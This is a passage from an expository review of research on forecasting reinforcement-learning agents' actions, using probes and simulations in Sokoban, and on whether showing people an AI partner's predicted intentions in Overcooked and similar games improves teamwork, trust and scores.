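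Even people who could read such a model perfectly would learn only what the AI expects them to do. This could explain a collision afterward, for example if the AI had expected the person to stop. To predict what the AI will do, people would also have to work out how it will act on its expectation.

### What access to the agent's plans adds

A predictor can forecast an agent's moves more directly from the computation that produces them. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much this helps in Sokoban, a single-player puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained four kinds of agent and gave a separate predictor part of what each agent had computed.

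| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches through possible futures in a learned model of the game | The simulated future that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use such a model | All its simulated futures |
| DRC | Runs a recurrent network several times per move, without a model of the game | Activations from every run |
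| IMPALA | Passes the current state through a network | Activations from a late layer |

The main task was to predict the agent's next five actions:

P(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅ | s, a₀, I)

Here, s is the current state, a₀ is the action the agent has just chosen, and I is the extra information from inside the agent. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. The researchers trained the predictors on up to 50,000 recorded steps and tested them on 10,000 others.

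The predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time without any inside information, and 87% of the time with access to MuZero's plan. If mistakes at each step were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The gain for Thinker was similar, while the gains from the activations of DRC and IMPALA were moderate. A simulated future is already a list of moves, so the predictor only has to learn how reliable it is. The predictor has to decode activations first, and 50,000 steps may not be enough to learn how.

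The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted visits that happened with the share of actual visits that were predicted. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square has no effect on the reward, so an agent can ignore it, and its activations may contain no information about it. This limits how much access to an agent's internals can help a human teammate, who may care about things the agent never learned to represent. The planning agents could avoid this problem here because the researchers had trained their models of the game to reproduce the whole picture, including details that did not affect the reward.

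Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activations helped because they contained a plan or only because they described the puzzle in a more convenient form. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a plan in the activations. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. When drawn on the board, these predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

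Bush and colleagues then showed that the agent used these plans, which a probe alone can't establish. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations at chosen squares:

new activations = old activations + w_k

where w_k is the probe's list of weights for answer k. On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction they wanted. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of puzzles, compared with 27.8% when they added random weights. In puzzles where it had to push a box along the longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan of a similar network even more precisely. They identified separate channels for the directions in which boxes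 will move, and found that the network extends its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

Agents with no built-in planner can therefore still contain useful plans, but researchers have to work out what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose squares and directions because these suit Sokoban, and they studied an agent that had trained ten times as long as the DRC agent in Chung and colleagues' experiment. The Overcooked agents that people play with would need their own investigation.

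### Running the agent in a simulation

Another approach requires a copy of the agent but no understanding of how it works. Chung and colleagues trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They let DRC and IMPALA act in it for five steps and gave the predictor a record of the simulated run. The world model was very accurate, so the simulated run almost matched the real game. With this record, predictions of both actions and the blue square were better for DRC and IMPALA than the predictions for MuZero and Thinker based on their plans.

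The researchers did not simulate the two planners because a simulated planner has to search five steps ahead from each point in the run. The world model would therefore have to stay accurate for ten steps, but they allowed every method only five.

They then made accurate world models harder to learn by using a much smaller network, making a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random, or showing the agent up to one step away from its true position. The small network's errors included a picture of the agent pushing a box through a wall. With random failures, the agent's next five moves all succeed only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so a simulation that assumes every move succeeds will usually go wrong somewhere.

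In these tests, action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. MuZero's search depends more on predicting rewards and values than on predicting exact states, so it can produce a good plan even when its picture of the future is imperfect. A simulated agent given a strange, faulty picture may do something it would never do in the real game. The results for the blue square were mixed. These tests used only one trained agent of each kind, compared with three in the main experiment, so the exact sizes of the drops in accuracy are less certain.

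Simulation would be harder with a human teammate. Sokoban has one player, but in a shared kitchen the next state also depends on what the person does, so the world model would have to predict the person's moves too. If it predicted each move correctly 80% of the time, it would get five in a row right only about a third of the time. Using the agent's own plan avoids the extra simulation, but that plan also depends on what the agent expects its partner to do.

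### A report is not a forecast

MuZero searches again before every move, and the new search may change the planned actions, so the agent may never carry out the plan it had a few steps earlier. The plan therefore shows what the agent has chosen for now and is not a forecast of what it will do.

To forecast MuZero's actions, Chung and colleagues' predictor took MuZero's plan as input and learned from the actions MuZero then took. If the agent tended to keep to the first two moves of a plan and change the fifth, the predictor could learn to give the fifth move less weight. A screen that only displayed the plan would give all five moves equal weight.

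The difference also matters for an agent that chooses a subtask and then the moves for it. If such an agent shows "fetch an onion" on the screen, the message is true if that is its current subtask, even if it drops it a moment later. If the agent drops this subtask in three out of ten cases when its partner is closer to the onions, it would still report "fetch an onion" in all of them, whereas a predictor trained on its later behaviour could learn to give a probability of 0.7 that it will fetch one. A person needs the probability to decide whether to leave the onions to the agent, but may find the report more helpful for understanding why the agent has just turned round.

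Reports do have an advantage in timing. If the robot at the obstacle computes its whole route in advance, a report can show that it has chosen the upper route before it moves. An outside predictor that has seen the robot take each route equally often can only give each a probability of one half until the robot's movements reveal its choice. If the robot then changes its plan, the report can change at once, while the outside predictor may again have to wait for a visible sign.

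An external predictor can forecast an agent's actions even if the agent has no plan. IMPALA, for example, chooses one action at a time and has no list of future moves to display, but its behaviour is regular enough for a predictor to learn from.

### Treating the agent as a black box

Wang and colleagues treat the target agent as a black box, so their predictor learns only from the agent's visible behaviour. The main benefit is that the method can work with any agent whose behaviour someone can record. An independent group could therefore build a predictor even for an agent that a company won't open to outsiders. A probe or a plan display, by contrast, needs access to the agent's internals and has to suit its particular design.

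Black-box prediction also leaves the agent's performance unchanged. Designers could instead choose an agent that is easier to understand, such as a decision tree, but Wang and colleagues note that explainable agents may perform worse. A planning agent can perform well but take longer to train. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, MuZero needed about seven days on one graphics processor and IMPALA about one.

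An external predictor needs a large set of recordings of the agent, which may become out of date whenever the developer retrains it. The recordings also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the predictor. Wang and colleagues trained their predictor on games between artificial agents, and it was generally less accurate when the target agent played with people. They suggest that people are more varied and act more randomly, which creates situations that are missing from the training data.

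External predictors are particularly weak at forecasting rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 steps, 50,000 recorded steps will contain about five examples. If it does so once in 50,000 steps, the same recording has a 37% chance of containing none. A predictor that never forecasts the dangerous action would still be right more than 99.9% of the time, and its high accuracy would hide the problem, as it did when a constant answer was used for the agent that nearly always went to landmark 3. A more sensitive predictor can raise more false alarms, and Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that was about to do nothing wrong.

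Access to an agent's internals can help with rare cases because an observer can see a plan before the agent has ever carried it out. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent forming plans in puzzles unlike those it had trained on, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. These examples are encouraging, but they were selected, so they don't show how often plans read this way would be correct in the cases that matter most.

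A black-box predictor also doesn't explain why the agent will act as predicted. Its arrows may correctly show that a chef will go left, but not whether the chef wants an onion or is getting out of the way. The person at the screen has to guess, and the guess affects what they do next, because a chef who wants an onion will soon need space at the pot, while one who is making room will probably come back. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest also predicting the agent's current goal. They also warn that someone could tamper with a predictor to mislead the people who rely on it. Checking the agent alone would not reveal the tampering, because the agent's policy would be unchanged.

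If a developer can supply an agent's plans, the best way to use them is probably to feed them to a predictor that learns from what the agent did next, as Chung and colleagues did in their experiment. The self-play and fictitious co-play agents that Wang and colleagues wanted to predict produce no such plans, so it is natural to start with recordings of the agents' play.

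## How is an intention predictor for humans built?

To build their predictor, Wang and colleagues first record the target agent playing Overcooked with many partners, then train a network on these recordings to predict the agent's actions. They run the network during games with people and draw its predictions on the screen as arrows.

### Recording the target agent

The target agent plays some of the recorded games with a copy of itself and the rest with partners from a separate group of ten agents, five trained by self-play and five by fictitious co-play. Wang and colleagues kept three versions of each of the ten, which earned about 35%, 70% and 100% of that agent's best reward. They left out the untrained partners that Strouse and colleagues had also used, because they assumed that people have at least a basic level of skill.

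Weaker partners get in the way and leave jobs half done, so the recordings include the target agent's reactions when a game goes badly. Wang and colleagues also varied which of the two chefs the target agent controlled, and whether its partner acted deterministically or with some randomness. They recorded five episodes of 800 steps for each combination. Their total fits this count:

31 partners × 2 roles × 2 kinds of partner behaviour × 5 episodes × 800 steps = 496,000 steps

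The 31 partners are the three versions of each of the ten agents, plus the copy of the target agent.

Wang and colleagues ran their games with people at five steps per second, so a human partner would need about 28 hours to play 496,000 steps. The researchers would also have to recruit people again for every new or retrained agent, and they considered human data too expensive to be practical.

Artificial partners are a better substitute for people here than they would be in a model of human behaviour, because the predictor has to learn how the target agent acts, not how people play, and those actions always come from the real agent. The partner only affects which situations the agent gets into, so an artificial one is good enough if it creates the same situations as a person would.

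It may not do so if people have a preference that no artificial partner has, like the player who dislikes onions and cooks tomato soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* recommends adding partners with such preferences to the pool, even if they earn less reward. Another option is a model that learns to imitate many simulated players and then adjusts to a few recordings of people, as in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). That model is meant to train cooperative agents, but it could also supply partners for a predictor's recordings. Saved versions of differing skill are still used, for instance in the pool of 16 partners in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

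Wang and colleagues used six of the ten partner agents for training data, two to help decide when to stop training, and two for the final test. This division tests the predictor with unfamiliar partners, although they came from the same kinds of training as the familiar ones. Randomly dividing the recordings by time step could have put almost identical moments from one game in both the training and test data.

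### From ten steps of play to three predictions

At every time step, the network receives the last ten states, including the current one, and both chefs' earlier actions. The target agent's next action hasn't happened yet, so zeros fill its place in the input. The network predicts this action and the two after it. At five steps per second, it uses two seconds of play to predict the next 0.6 seconds.

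A convolutional network processes each state by passing small filters over the grid to pick out local patterns, such as a chef standing next to a pot. A simpler layer processes the actions. It receives six numbers for each chef, with a 1 for the action the chef took and a 0 for each of the others. The model joins the two results into one summary for each of the ten steps.

The ten summaries then go through a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Each of its four layers compares the steps with one another and updates each summary with relevant information from the others. This lets the model base its forecast on patterns that no single state contains, such as the agent being stuck behind its partner. A small final network turns the result into 18 probabilities, one for each of six possible actions at each of three steps.

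Wang and colleagues trained another agent by fictitious co-play and copied its convolutional layers into the predictor, instead of starting from random weights. An agent that can play Overcooked has already learned to pick out what matters in the kitchen, so its layers are a good starting point. The target agent's own layers might have been better, but copying them would have required access to its internals.

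The loss is the same kind of penalty that ToMnet uses for the next action, added up over three actions:

L = −Σ Σ yᵢⱼ · log(ŷᵢⱼ), summed over the steps i = 1 to 3 and the actions j = 1 to 6

Here ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives action j at step i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent took that action and 0 if it didn't. If the model gives the three correct actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.22 + 0.51 + 0.69 ≈ 1.43. A model that gave all six actions equal probability would have a loss of 5.38.

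### A route the agent never takes

The model predicts each of the three actions independently of the other two. Wang and colleagues chose this simplification because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With six possible actions, there are 216 sequences of three and about 60 million sequences of ten, most of which would seldom or never appear in the recordings. Separate predictions require only 18 probabilities for three actions and 60 for ten. The researchers describe the result as an approximate solution that can serve as a baseline.

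An invented example shows the drawback of predicting each step separately. Suppose the agent is heading for a cell two columns to the left and one row up. It goes up-left-left, left-up-left and left-left-up equally often, and its last ten steps give no clue to which route it will take this time. At each of the three steps, the probability of "left" is then 2/3 and the probability of "up" is 1/3. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly will show left-left-left, because "left" is the most likely action at each step. Multiplying its separate predictions gives the following probabilities for whole routes.

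| Route | True probability | Product of the separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| up, left, left | 1/3 | 4/27 |
| left, up, left | 1/3 | 4/27 |
| left, left, up | 1/3 | 4/27 |
| left, left, left | 0 | 8/27 |
| Any route with two or three ups | 0 | 7/27 |

More than half of the probability goes to routes the agent never takes. The arrows also end in the wrong place, although all three real routes lead to the same cell. Someone who trusts the arrows might step into that cell and get in the agent's way.

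More training data would not help, because the model's probabilities for the individual steps are already correct. Scoring by the share of correct actions would not reveal the problem either. Left-left-left always matches two of the agent's three actions, or 67%. Always showing up-left-left would match only 56% of the actions on average, even though it would get the whole sequence right a third of the time.

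The display corrects itself as the agent moves. If the agent goes up first, the rest of its route is certain, and if it goes left twice, the next move must be up. The false arrows therefore last two steps at most, or 0.4 seconds. In a longer forecast, they could last longer and lead further from the agent's real path.

The same problem occurs in machine translation. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts each word without knowing which others have been chosen. Such a model may translate "Thank you" into German as "Danke Dank", mixing the two correct translations "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank". *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes the equivalent for a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Separate forecasts for each moment can put the robot on the left, then on the right, then on the left again.

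One remedy is to predict the actions in order and take the earlier predictions into account:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | h) = P(y₁ | h) · P(y₂ | h, y₁) · P(y₃ | h, y₁, y₂)

where h is the recent history and y₁ to y₃ are the three actions. In the example, the model would begin with "left". It would then find "left" and "up" equally likely, and whichever it chose, only one action would remain possible. The display would always show a route that the agent sometimes takes. This method is slow for long outputs, which is why Gu and colleagues wanted to produce all the words of a translation at once. Their parallel system was about ten times faster, at some cost in quality. A forecast of three actions has much less time to save.

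A display that shows a single route will still be wrong two times in three. Huang's remedy is to keep several complete routes, each with its own probability. Applied to actions, this gives

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | h) = Σ wₖ · Pₖ(y₁ | h) · Pₖ(y₂ | h) · Pₖ(y₃ | h), summed over the routes k

where wₖ is the probability of route k. The model chooses a route once and keeps to it for all three steps. A screen could draw the three routes as faint lines, and the person would see that they all end in the same cell. Too many lines would clutter a small kitchen, though, so a designer might draw only the likeliest two or mark just the shared destination.

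For such short forecasts, the model could also learn the probabilities of all 216 sequences directly. The training partners supplied at least 288,000 steps, an average of more than 1,300 per sequence, although most would belong to common sequences. For forecasts of six actions, the average would fall to about six steps per sequence. Rare sequences are therefore a much more serious concern for long forecasts than for the three-action forecasts of Wang and colleagues.

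### Actions, subtasks or goals

The arrows and icons on the screen mark where the agent is expected to be when it takes each action, so an early error can put every later arrow in the wrong place. The size and transparency of the arrows and icons change gradually along the trail. The trail shows only the chosen actions, so a prediction with a probability of 0.4 can look the same as one with 0.9.

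*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare this display with the alternatives by classifying messages by transparency, level of abstraction and modality. Transparency describes whether a message reveals the agent's current state, its reasoning or its future plans. The level of abstraction ranges from immediate actions through short-term plans to overall goals, and the modality is the sense that the message uses. The arrows are visual and show future plans at the level of immediate actions.

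Predicting actions requires no knowledge of the task, because the recordings already show which actions the agent took. Subtasks are easier to understand and describe more of what the agent will do, but somebody has to define them. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an Overcooked agent that chooses among "macro-actions" such as collecting an ingredient or serving soup. A predictor for an agent without macro-actions could learn similar labels if a program labeled each step in the recordings with what the agent achieved next. For example, if the agent picks up an onion at step 50, the program could label the steps leading up to it "fetching an onion". This would still treat the agent as a black box, but the program would have to include the rules of the kitchen.

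Li and colleagues suggest matching the message to how well people know the task. An experienced player may need only a small cue, while a beginner may need to see the agent's plan or its reasons. They also advise against mixing levels of abstraction in one cue. To show both the route and the goal, a designer could draw arrows for the route and separately highlight the pot.

A display can also show places instead of movements. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze game in which two players take turns moving one token. Each player sees different walls, so a path that is blocked for one may be open to the other. A player can mark a series of squares on the maze, with one colour for the person's marks and another for the agent's.

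These squares are requests, because they mark where the sender wants the partner to take the token. Wang and colleagues' arrows forecast what the agent itself will do. Both can look like a path on a map, so a display has to make clear whose path it is. A forecast is wrong if the agent goes elsewhere, but a partner can have good reasons to ignore a request, such as a wall that the sender can't see.

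Chen and colleagues' agent plans ahead by simulating possible moves, and gives itself a small bonus for reaching squares that the person marked:

bonus = λ^(m − i)

where m is the number of marked squares, i is a square's position in the series and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The last square earns the full bonus of 1 and earlier ones earn less, so the agent may take a shortcut if it knows one.

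Eighteen students each played three games with this agent and three with one that considered only a single marked square. Teams succeeded 5.56 percentage points more often with the longer requests, a difference of three games out of the 54 played with each agent. The agents also differed in how they used the request, because the single-square agent received no bonus and used the square only to choose between equally good moves. In simulations where both versions received a bonus, teams took about 44 steps with full routes and 46 with only the first square, which suggests that the additional squares help a little. Many participants liked the longer routes because they made the agent easier to understand, but some were frustrated when it seemed to ignore the paths they had marked.

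### Pictures, speech and touch

The arrows suit Overcooked because both chefs and the whole kitchen fit on one screen. Wang and colleagues note that communication would be harder where people have no such overview. In a real room, a robot could project its path onto the floor, an example from Li and colleagues. They point out that visual signals show exact locations well but can get lost in cluttered surroundings. Sounds reach people who are looking elsewhere, but noise can drown them out and frequent sounds are irritating. Vibrations work in a noisy factory and reach only the person wearing the device, but they can express less.

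Modality also limits what a message can contain. Saying "left, left, up" takes longer than the 0.6 seconds in which the agent makes these moves, so speech is better suited to subtasks and goals. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a robot chef that communicates in sentences. It can state its own goal ("My current goal is preparing the lettuce"), the goal it expects the person to pursue, and the action it is performing. It gets this information from a plan based on a hand-written description of the recipe. A black-box agent doesn't provide such a plan.

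### Always, or only when it matters?

Wang and colleagues' arrows stay on the screen throughout the game, so the person can ignore them most of the time and glance at them when needed. If messages demand attention, as speech does, the system needs a rule for when to send them.

Gao and colleagues' robot explains itself only when the person seems to have a different plan. It compares the person's movements with those it would expect under each possible plan, much as in inverse planning, and gives an explanation when

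P(the person is following the robot's plan | behaviour so far) < τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. If the robot expects the person to fetch a plate and the person reaches for more lettuce, the probability falls and the robot explains. Here an internal model of the person decides when to tell the person about the robot. The robot treats its own plan as the correct one, so its messages also instruct. If the person keeps taking lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan around that choice.

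Another approach is to weigh the benefit of a message against the cost of interrupting. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach for teams that has settings for the cost of an intervention, for a threshold and for the chance that people follow its advice. A simple rule along these lines for the kitchen would show a warning when

(chance of a collision) × (chance that the person reacts) × (steps lost in a collision) > cost of the interruption in steps

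Suppose a collision wastes six steps, an interruption wastes one, and the person reacts to 90% of warnings. If the chance of a collision is 0.3, a warning saves 1.6 steps on average, more than the interruption wastes, so it is worth showing. If the chance is 0.1, the warning saves only about half a step and should not be shown. In practice, these quantities are hard to estimate, especially the number of steps an interruption wastes.

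Some experimental evidence supports being selective about when to speak. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode in a simulated self-driving car while watching the road or using a phone. One version of the car's assistant spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. People found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, but trusted it no more than the other. The researchers chose its behavior in each of six situations beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that a program could make these choices well. The passengers also had no part in the driving, so the experiment doesn't show how delays affect people who have to act, such as a cook who may walk into the other chef before the message arrives.

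A message can wait longer if it describes something further in the future. Li and colleagues recommend holding back information about future plans until the person has a quiet moment. This makes sense for a car's route to the airport, but not for arrows that cover the next 0.6 seconds, which could be out of date by then.

If the arrows appear only sometimes, the person can't tell whether missing arrows mean that no conflict is predicted or that the predictor has no confident forecast. A small "unsure" symbol would distinguish the two cases without covering more of the kitchen.

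## Does showing people an AI partner's intentions improve teamwork?

Wang and colleagues tested their arrows on 87 people, and teams that saw the predictions scored higher in four of the five kitchens. Other researchers have shown people an agent's intentions in much the same game and found no gain in scores, although in one experiment people trusted the agent more. The experiments differ in speed, display, agent and players, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree.

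### Higher scores in four kitchens

Wang and colleagues divided their participants, aged 18 to 55, into three groups. One group saw no predictions, one saw the trained predictor's arrows, and one saw random arrows without knowing they were random. If people play better simply because they think they are getting help, random arrows should also raise scores.

After a tutorial, each person played ten 80-second games, one with a self-play agent and one with a fictitious co-play agent in each of five kitchens. The team got the usual points for each soup, plus partial credit for soup still in progress at the end. The researchers removed about 1% of the games because something had clearly gone wrong, which left 860, or 430 with each agent.

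They first compared the three groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test. It ranks all the scores and measures how far each group's average rank lies from the middle:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ nᵢ · (rᵢ − (N + 1)/2)², summed over the three groups

Here N is the number of games, nᵢ the number in group i and rᵢ that group's average rank. If the display made no difference, H would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. H was 10.83 with the self-play agent (p = .004) and 15.23 with the fictitious co-play agent (p < .001), where p is the probability of an H at least that large if the display made no difference. Dividing H by N − 1 gives the share of the variation in ranks that is between groups, which was only 2.5% and 3.6% respectively. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between kitchens and between players.

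The researchers then compared the trained arrows with no arrows in each kitchen, correcting for the number of tests. Scores were significantly higher with the arrows in four kitchens: Coordination Ring, which is so narrow that the chefs easily block each other; Double Rings, where they have to agree on both routes and jobs; Double Counters, where coordination is easier but collisions are more harmful; and Matrix, where there are several sensible ways to divide the work. Random arrows brought no noticeable improvement.

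In the fifth kitchen, Clear Division, the three groups did not differ significantly. Recordings showed that most teams naturally split the work, with one player filling the pots at the top and the other serving. Their routes hardly crossed, so the arrows had few collisions to prevent. In recordings from other kitchens, people used the arrows to get out of the agent's way. In one kitchen, a person new to the agents could not have known without the arrows that the self-play agent would take the lower route to the serving counter even with someone standing in it, while the fictitious co-play agent would take the upper one.

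The overall tests treat every game as separate evidence, but each person played about five games with each agent, and a good player tends to do well in all of them. A standard correction for this is

effective number of games = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of games per person and ρ is the correlation between two games by the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the 430 games are worth about 239 independent ones, and H for the self-play agent falls to about 6.0, on the edge of significance.

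Comparisons within one kitchen are more reliable, because each person played there only once with each agent. But the same people played in every kitchen, so a group that happened to contain better players would score higher in all of them. The result in Clear Division is some evidence against this, since better players should have had an advantage there too.

### Understanding the partner

After every game, players gave four ratings from 1 to 7, including how well they could predict the AI teammate's intention. Wang and colleagues used this rating to measure situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Players who saw arrows from the trained predictor gave higher ratings than those who saw random arrows or none, and random arrows made no significant difference compared with no arrows. Players were also more satisfied with the trained predictor than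 with the random one, both with the self-play agent (p = .021) and with the fictitious co-play agent (p < .001).

These tests used 226 and 228 ratings from about 58 people, and ratings from the same person are usually similar. If the correlation between such ratings were 0.5, the difference in satisfaction would remain significant only with the fictitious co-play agent.

The researchers analysed ratings only from the four kitchens where scores had risen, so it is unclear whether people in Clear Division also felt that they understood the agent better. If they did, that would suggest that understanding the agent raises scores only when the players can get in each other's way.

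Asking people how well they can predict an agent is also a weak test of whether they can. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, asked factual questions instead. Their 48 participants watched a person and a robot work together in Minecraft and answered questions every two minutes. The screen showed no explanation of the robot's decisions in one condition, a short phrase about what the robot was doing in another, and the robot's decision tree in a third. The tree was a branching diagram of the rules the robot used to choose its actions, with the current branch highlighted.

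Both explanations improved people's answers about how the robot made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Neither helped them describe the current state of the game, probably because everyone could already see the robot's view on the screen.

The researchers then had 30 other people build a house of 89 objects with the robot, which could gather and craft materials but not build. Each person first built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once with each display. The solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower ones novices. All 30 had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

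Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without (p < .05). They were also slower when the screen showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing as well as its own rules. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected roughly what the robot would do, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. The researchers divided people by skill only after collecting the data, so the result needs to be repeated with groups fixed beforehand.

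The novices benefited from the phrase, even though it had not significantly improved predictions in the first experiment. The tree had significantly improved predictions, but it did not help them. Better predictions are therefore not enough if the display takes too long to read. Someone deciding whether to fetch more wood may only need to know that the robot is "gathering wood".

A later experiment, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, again used Overcooked, with 50 people in five groups of ten. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Two groups had the same decision-tree agent, but only one group saw the agent's tree between rounds. Seeing the tree did not directly improve scores. The trees had only two or three end points after simplification, so they may have shown people little that they couldn't learn by playing.

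Another group could change the agent by editing its tree between rounds. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group scored higher than both the people who could only look at the tree and those who never saw it.

An unreadable fictitious co-play agent did best where cooperation was compulsory. Where cooperation was optional, it did not differ significantly from the editable agent. These results are weak evidence about the value of readability, because the unreadable agent was already the stronger player. In simulations, it earned 403 points in one kitchen and 295 in the other, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree.

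### Agents that announce their intentions

Showing people the agent's intentions did not raise scores in the experiment most similar to Wang and colleagues'. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) had 60 people play Overcooked with an agent that follows a hand-written planning algorithm. Half of them saw its real intentions on the screen, from its overall goal down to its next movement. Everyone played 50 games of 50 seconds each. The researchers rotated or flipped the ten kitchens between blocks of games to limit the effect of practice on any one layout.

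Scores rose with practice but did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .370), and the informed group's average was slightly lower. Informed people pressed fewer keys (p = .046) but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as more efficient play. Informed people may have made fewer pointless moves because they knew where the agent was going.

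Wasting fewer moves produces more soup only if people use the saved time for something else. Across all players, those who pressed more keys scored higher, and teams scored lower when the agent did a larger share of the work. The researchers conclude that acting alone worked better in these kitchens than trying to coordinate with this agent. If so, a display that makes coordination easier would help little.

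Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used a stronger agent in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. The agent's design comes from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025). One network, the manager, picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and another network makes the moves. The manager's choice is easy to put into words, so the agent can tell people what it is doing without an external predictor.

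In a trial run with eight students, constant announcements overwhelmed the players. The researchers therefore limited messages to a few situations, such as when the person was in the agent's way or when the agent switched subtasks, and left at least six seconds between messages. Of the 38 people in the main experiment, 14 got no messages, 14 read them at the bottom of the screen and 10 heard them read by a computer voice. Each participant played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit.

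Teams without messages averaged 125 points per game and teams with messages averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = .136). The sample was small. The researchers calculated that it gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, which is large. If the true effect were the size they observed, about half a standard deviation, a repeat of the experiment would find it significant only about three times in ten.

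People with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (p = .087). Straight lines with these slopes and the groups' average scores rise from about 118 points in the first game to 132 in the last without messages, and from about 100 to 128 with them. So the people who got messages were mostly catching up. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that announcements help people adapt to the agent, but it is equally plausible that the messages distracted people at first and they learned to cope.

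### Trust and performance can move separately

Le Guillou and colleagues gave their questionnaire once, after the last game. The informed group trusted the agent more (p = .028) and thought it had contributed more to the team (p = .019). They also found the cooperation slightly more fluent, but this difference was not quite significant (p = .056), and there was no effect on a scale for the quality of the working relationship. A strict correction for testing four scales would require p to be below .0125, so the evidence for greater trust is suggestive at best.

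The display changed what people believed about the agent's contribution more than it changed the contribution itself. Le Guillou and colleagues welcome this as greater acceptance. But people who overestimate an agent's contribution may leave it tasks they would do better themselves. In this study, larger contributions from the agent were already associated with lower scores.

Paleja and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance. Their participants rated the robot that showed its decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot that explained nothing, although the tree didn't help novices and explanations slowed experts down. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, teams scored higher with the arrows, but people were no more satisfied with their AI partner. That makes sense, because the agents were identical in all three groups and the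 arrows did not come from them.

Speech weakened the bond people felt with the agent in Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment. On a seven-point scale, people who heard the agent speak rated this bond 3.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who read its messages and 4.7 for those who got none. This result remained significant after the researchers corrected for all 13 scales they tested (p = .003). Players reported no more mental effort with spoken messages than with written ones.

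The researchers' explanation is that people hear speech as a promise. If a human teammate says "I'll get the soup", the others leave the soup alone. But this agent's manager chooses a subtask again at every step, ten times a second, and often drops the one it has just announced. One person who read the messages complained that the agent "was going to do A and then did B or C". Others barely noticed the text because they were watching the middle of the screen. A voice is harder to overlook, so people would notice more of the announcements that the agent didn't follow.

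This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The speaking group had only ten members, and the voice depended on each person's browser and may sometimes have been unpleasant. Fernandes and Sardinha could test the explanation by giving the same voice to an agent that finishes what it announces. If people still feel less of a bond with that agent, the failure to finish announced actions is not the cause.

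### Advice from an outside coach

In all of these experiments, people had to work out for themselves what to do with the information. By contrast, the AI coach *Socratic* infers what each member of a team is trying to do and, if their intentions clash, pauses the task and recommends a plan. Its model of human behaviour came from 40 people who played two games with a robot partner and reported their intentions as they went.

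In one game, a person and a robot have to carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Each box needs both of them, but they can see only a small area around themselves and can't communicate. If the person walks to one box while the robot waits at another, nothing moves. The coach sees the whole scene and steps in when

g(best shared plan) − g(inferred intentions) > c + δ

where g is the score the team can expect, c is the cost of the interruption and δ is a safety margin. In this game, c was 1 time step and δ was 5, so the coach spoke only if it expected to save more than six steps. The second game was about rescuing seven flood victims at three sites, some of whom the team could reach only by working together.

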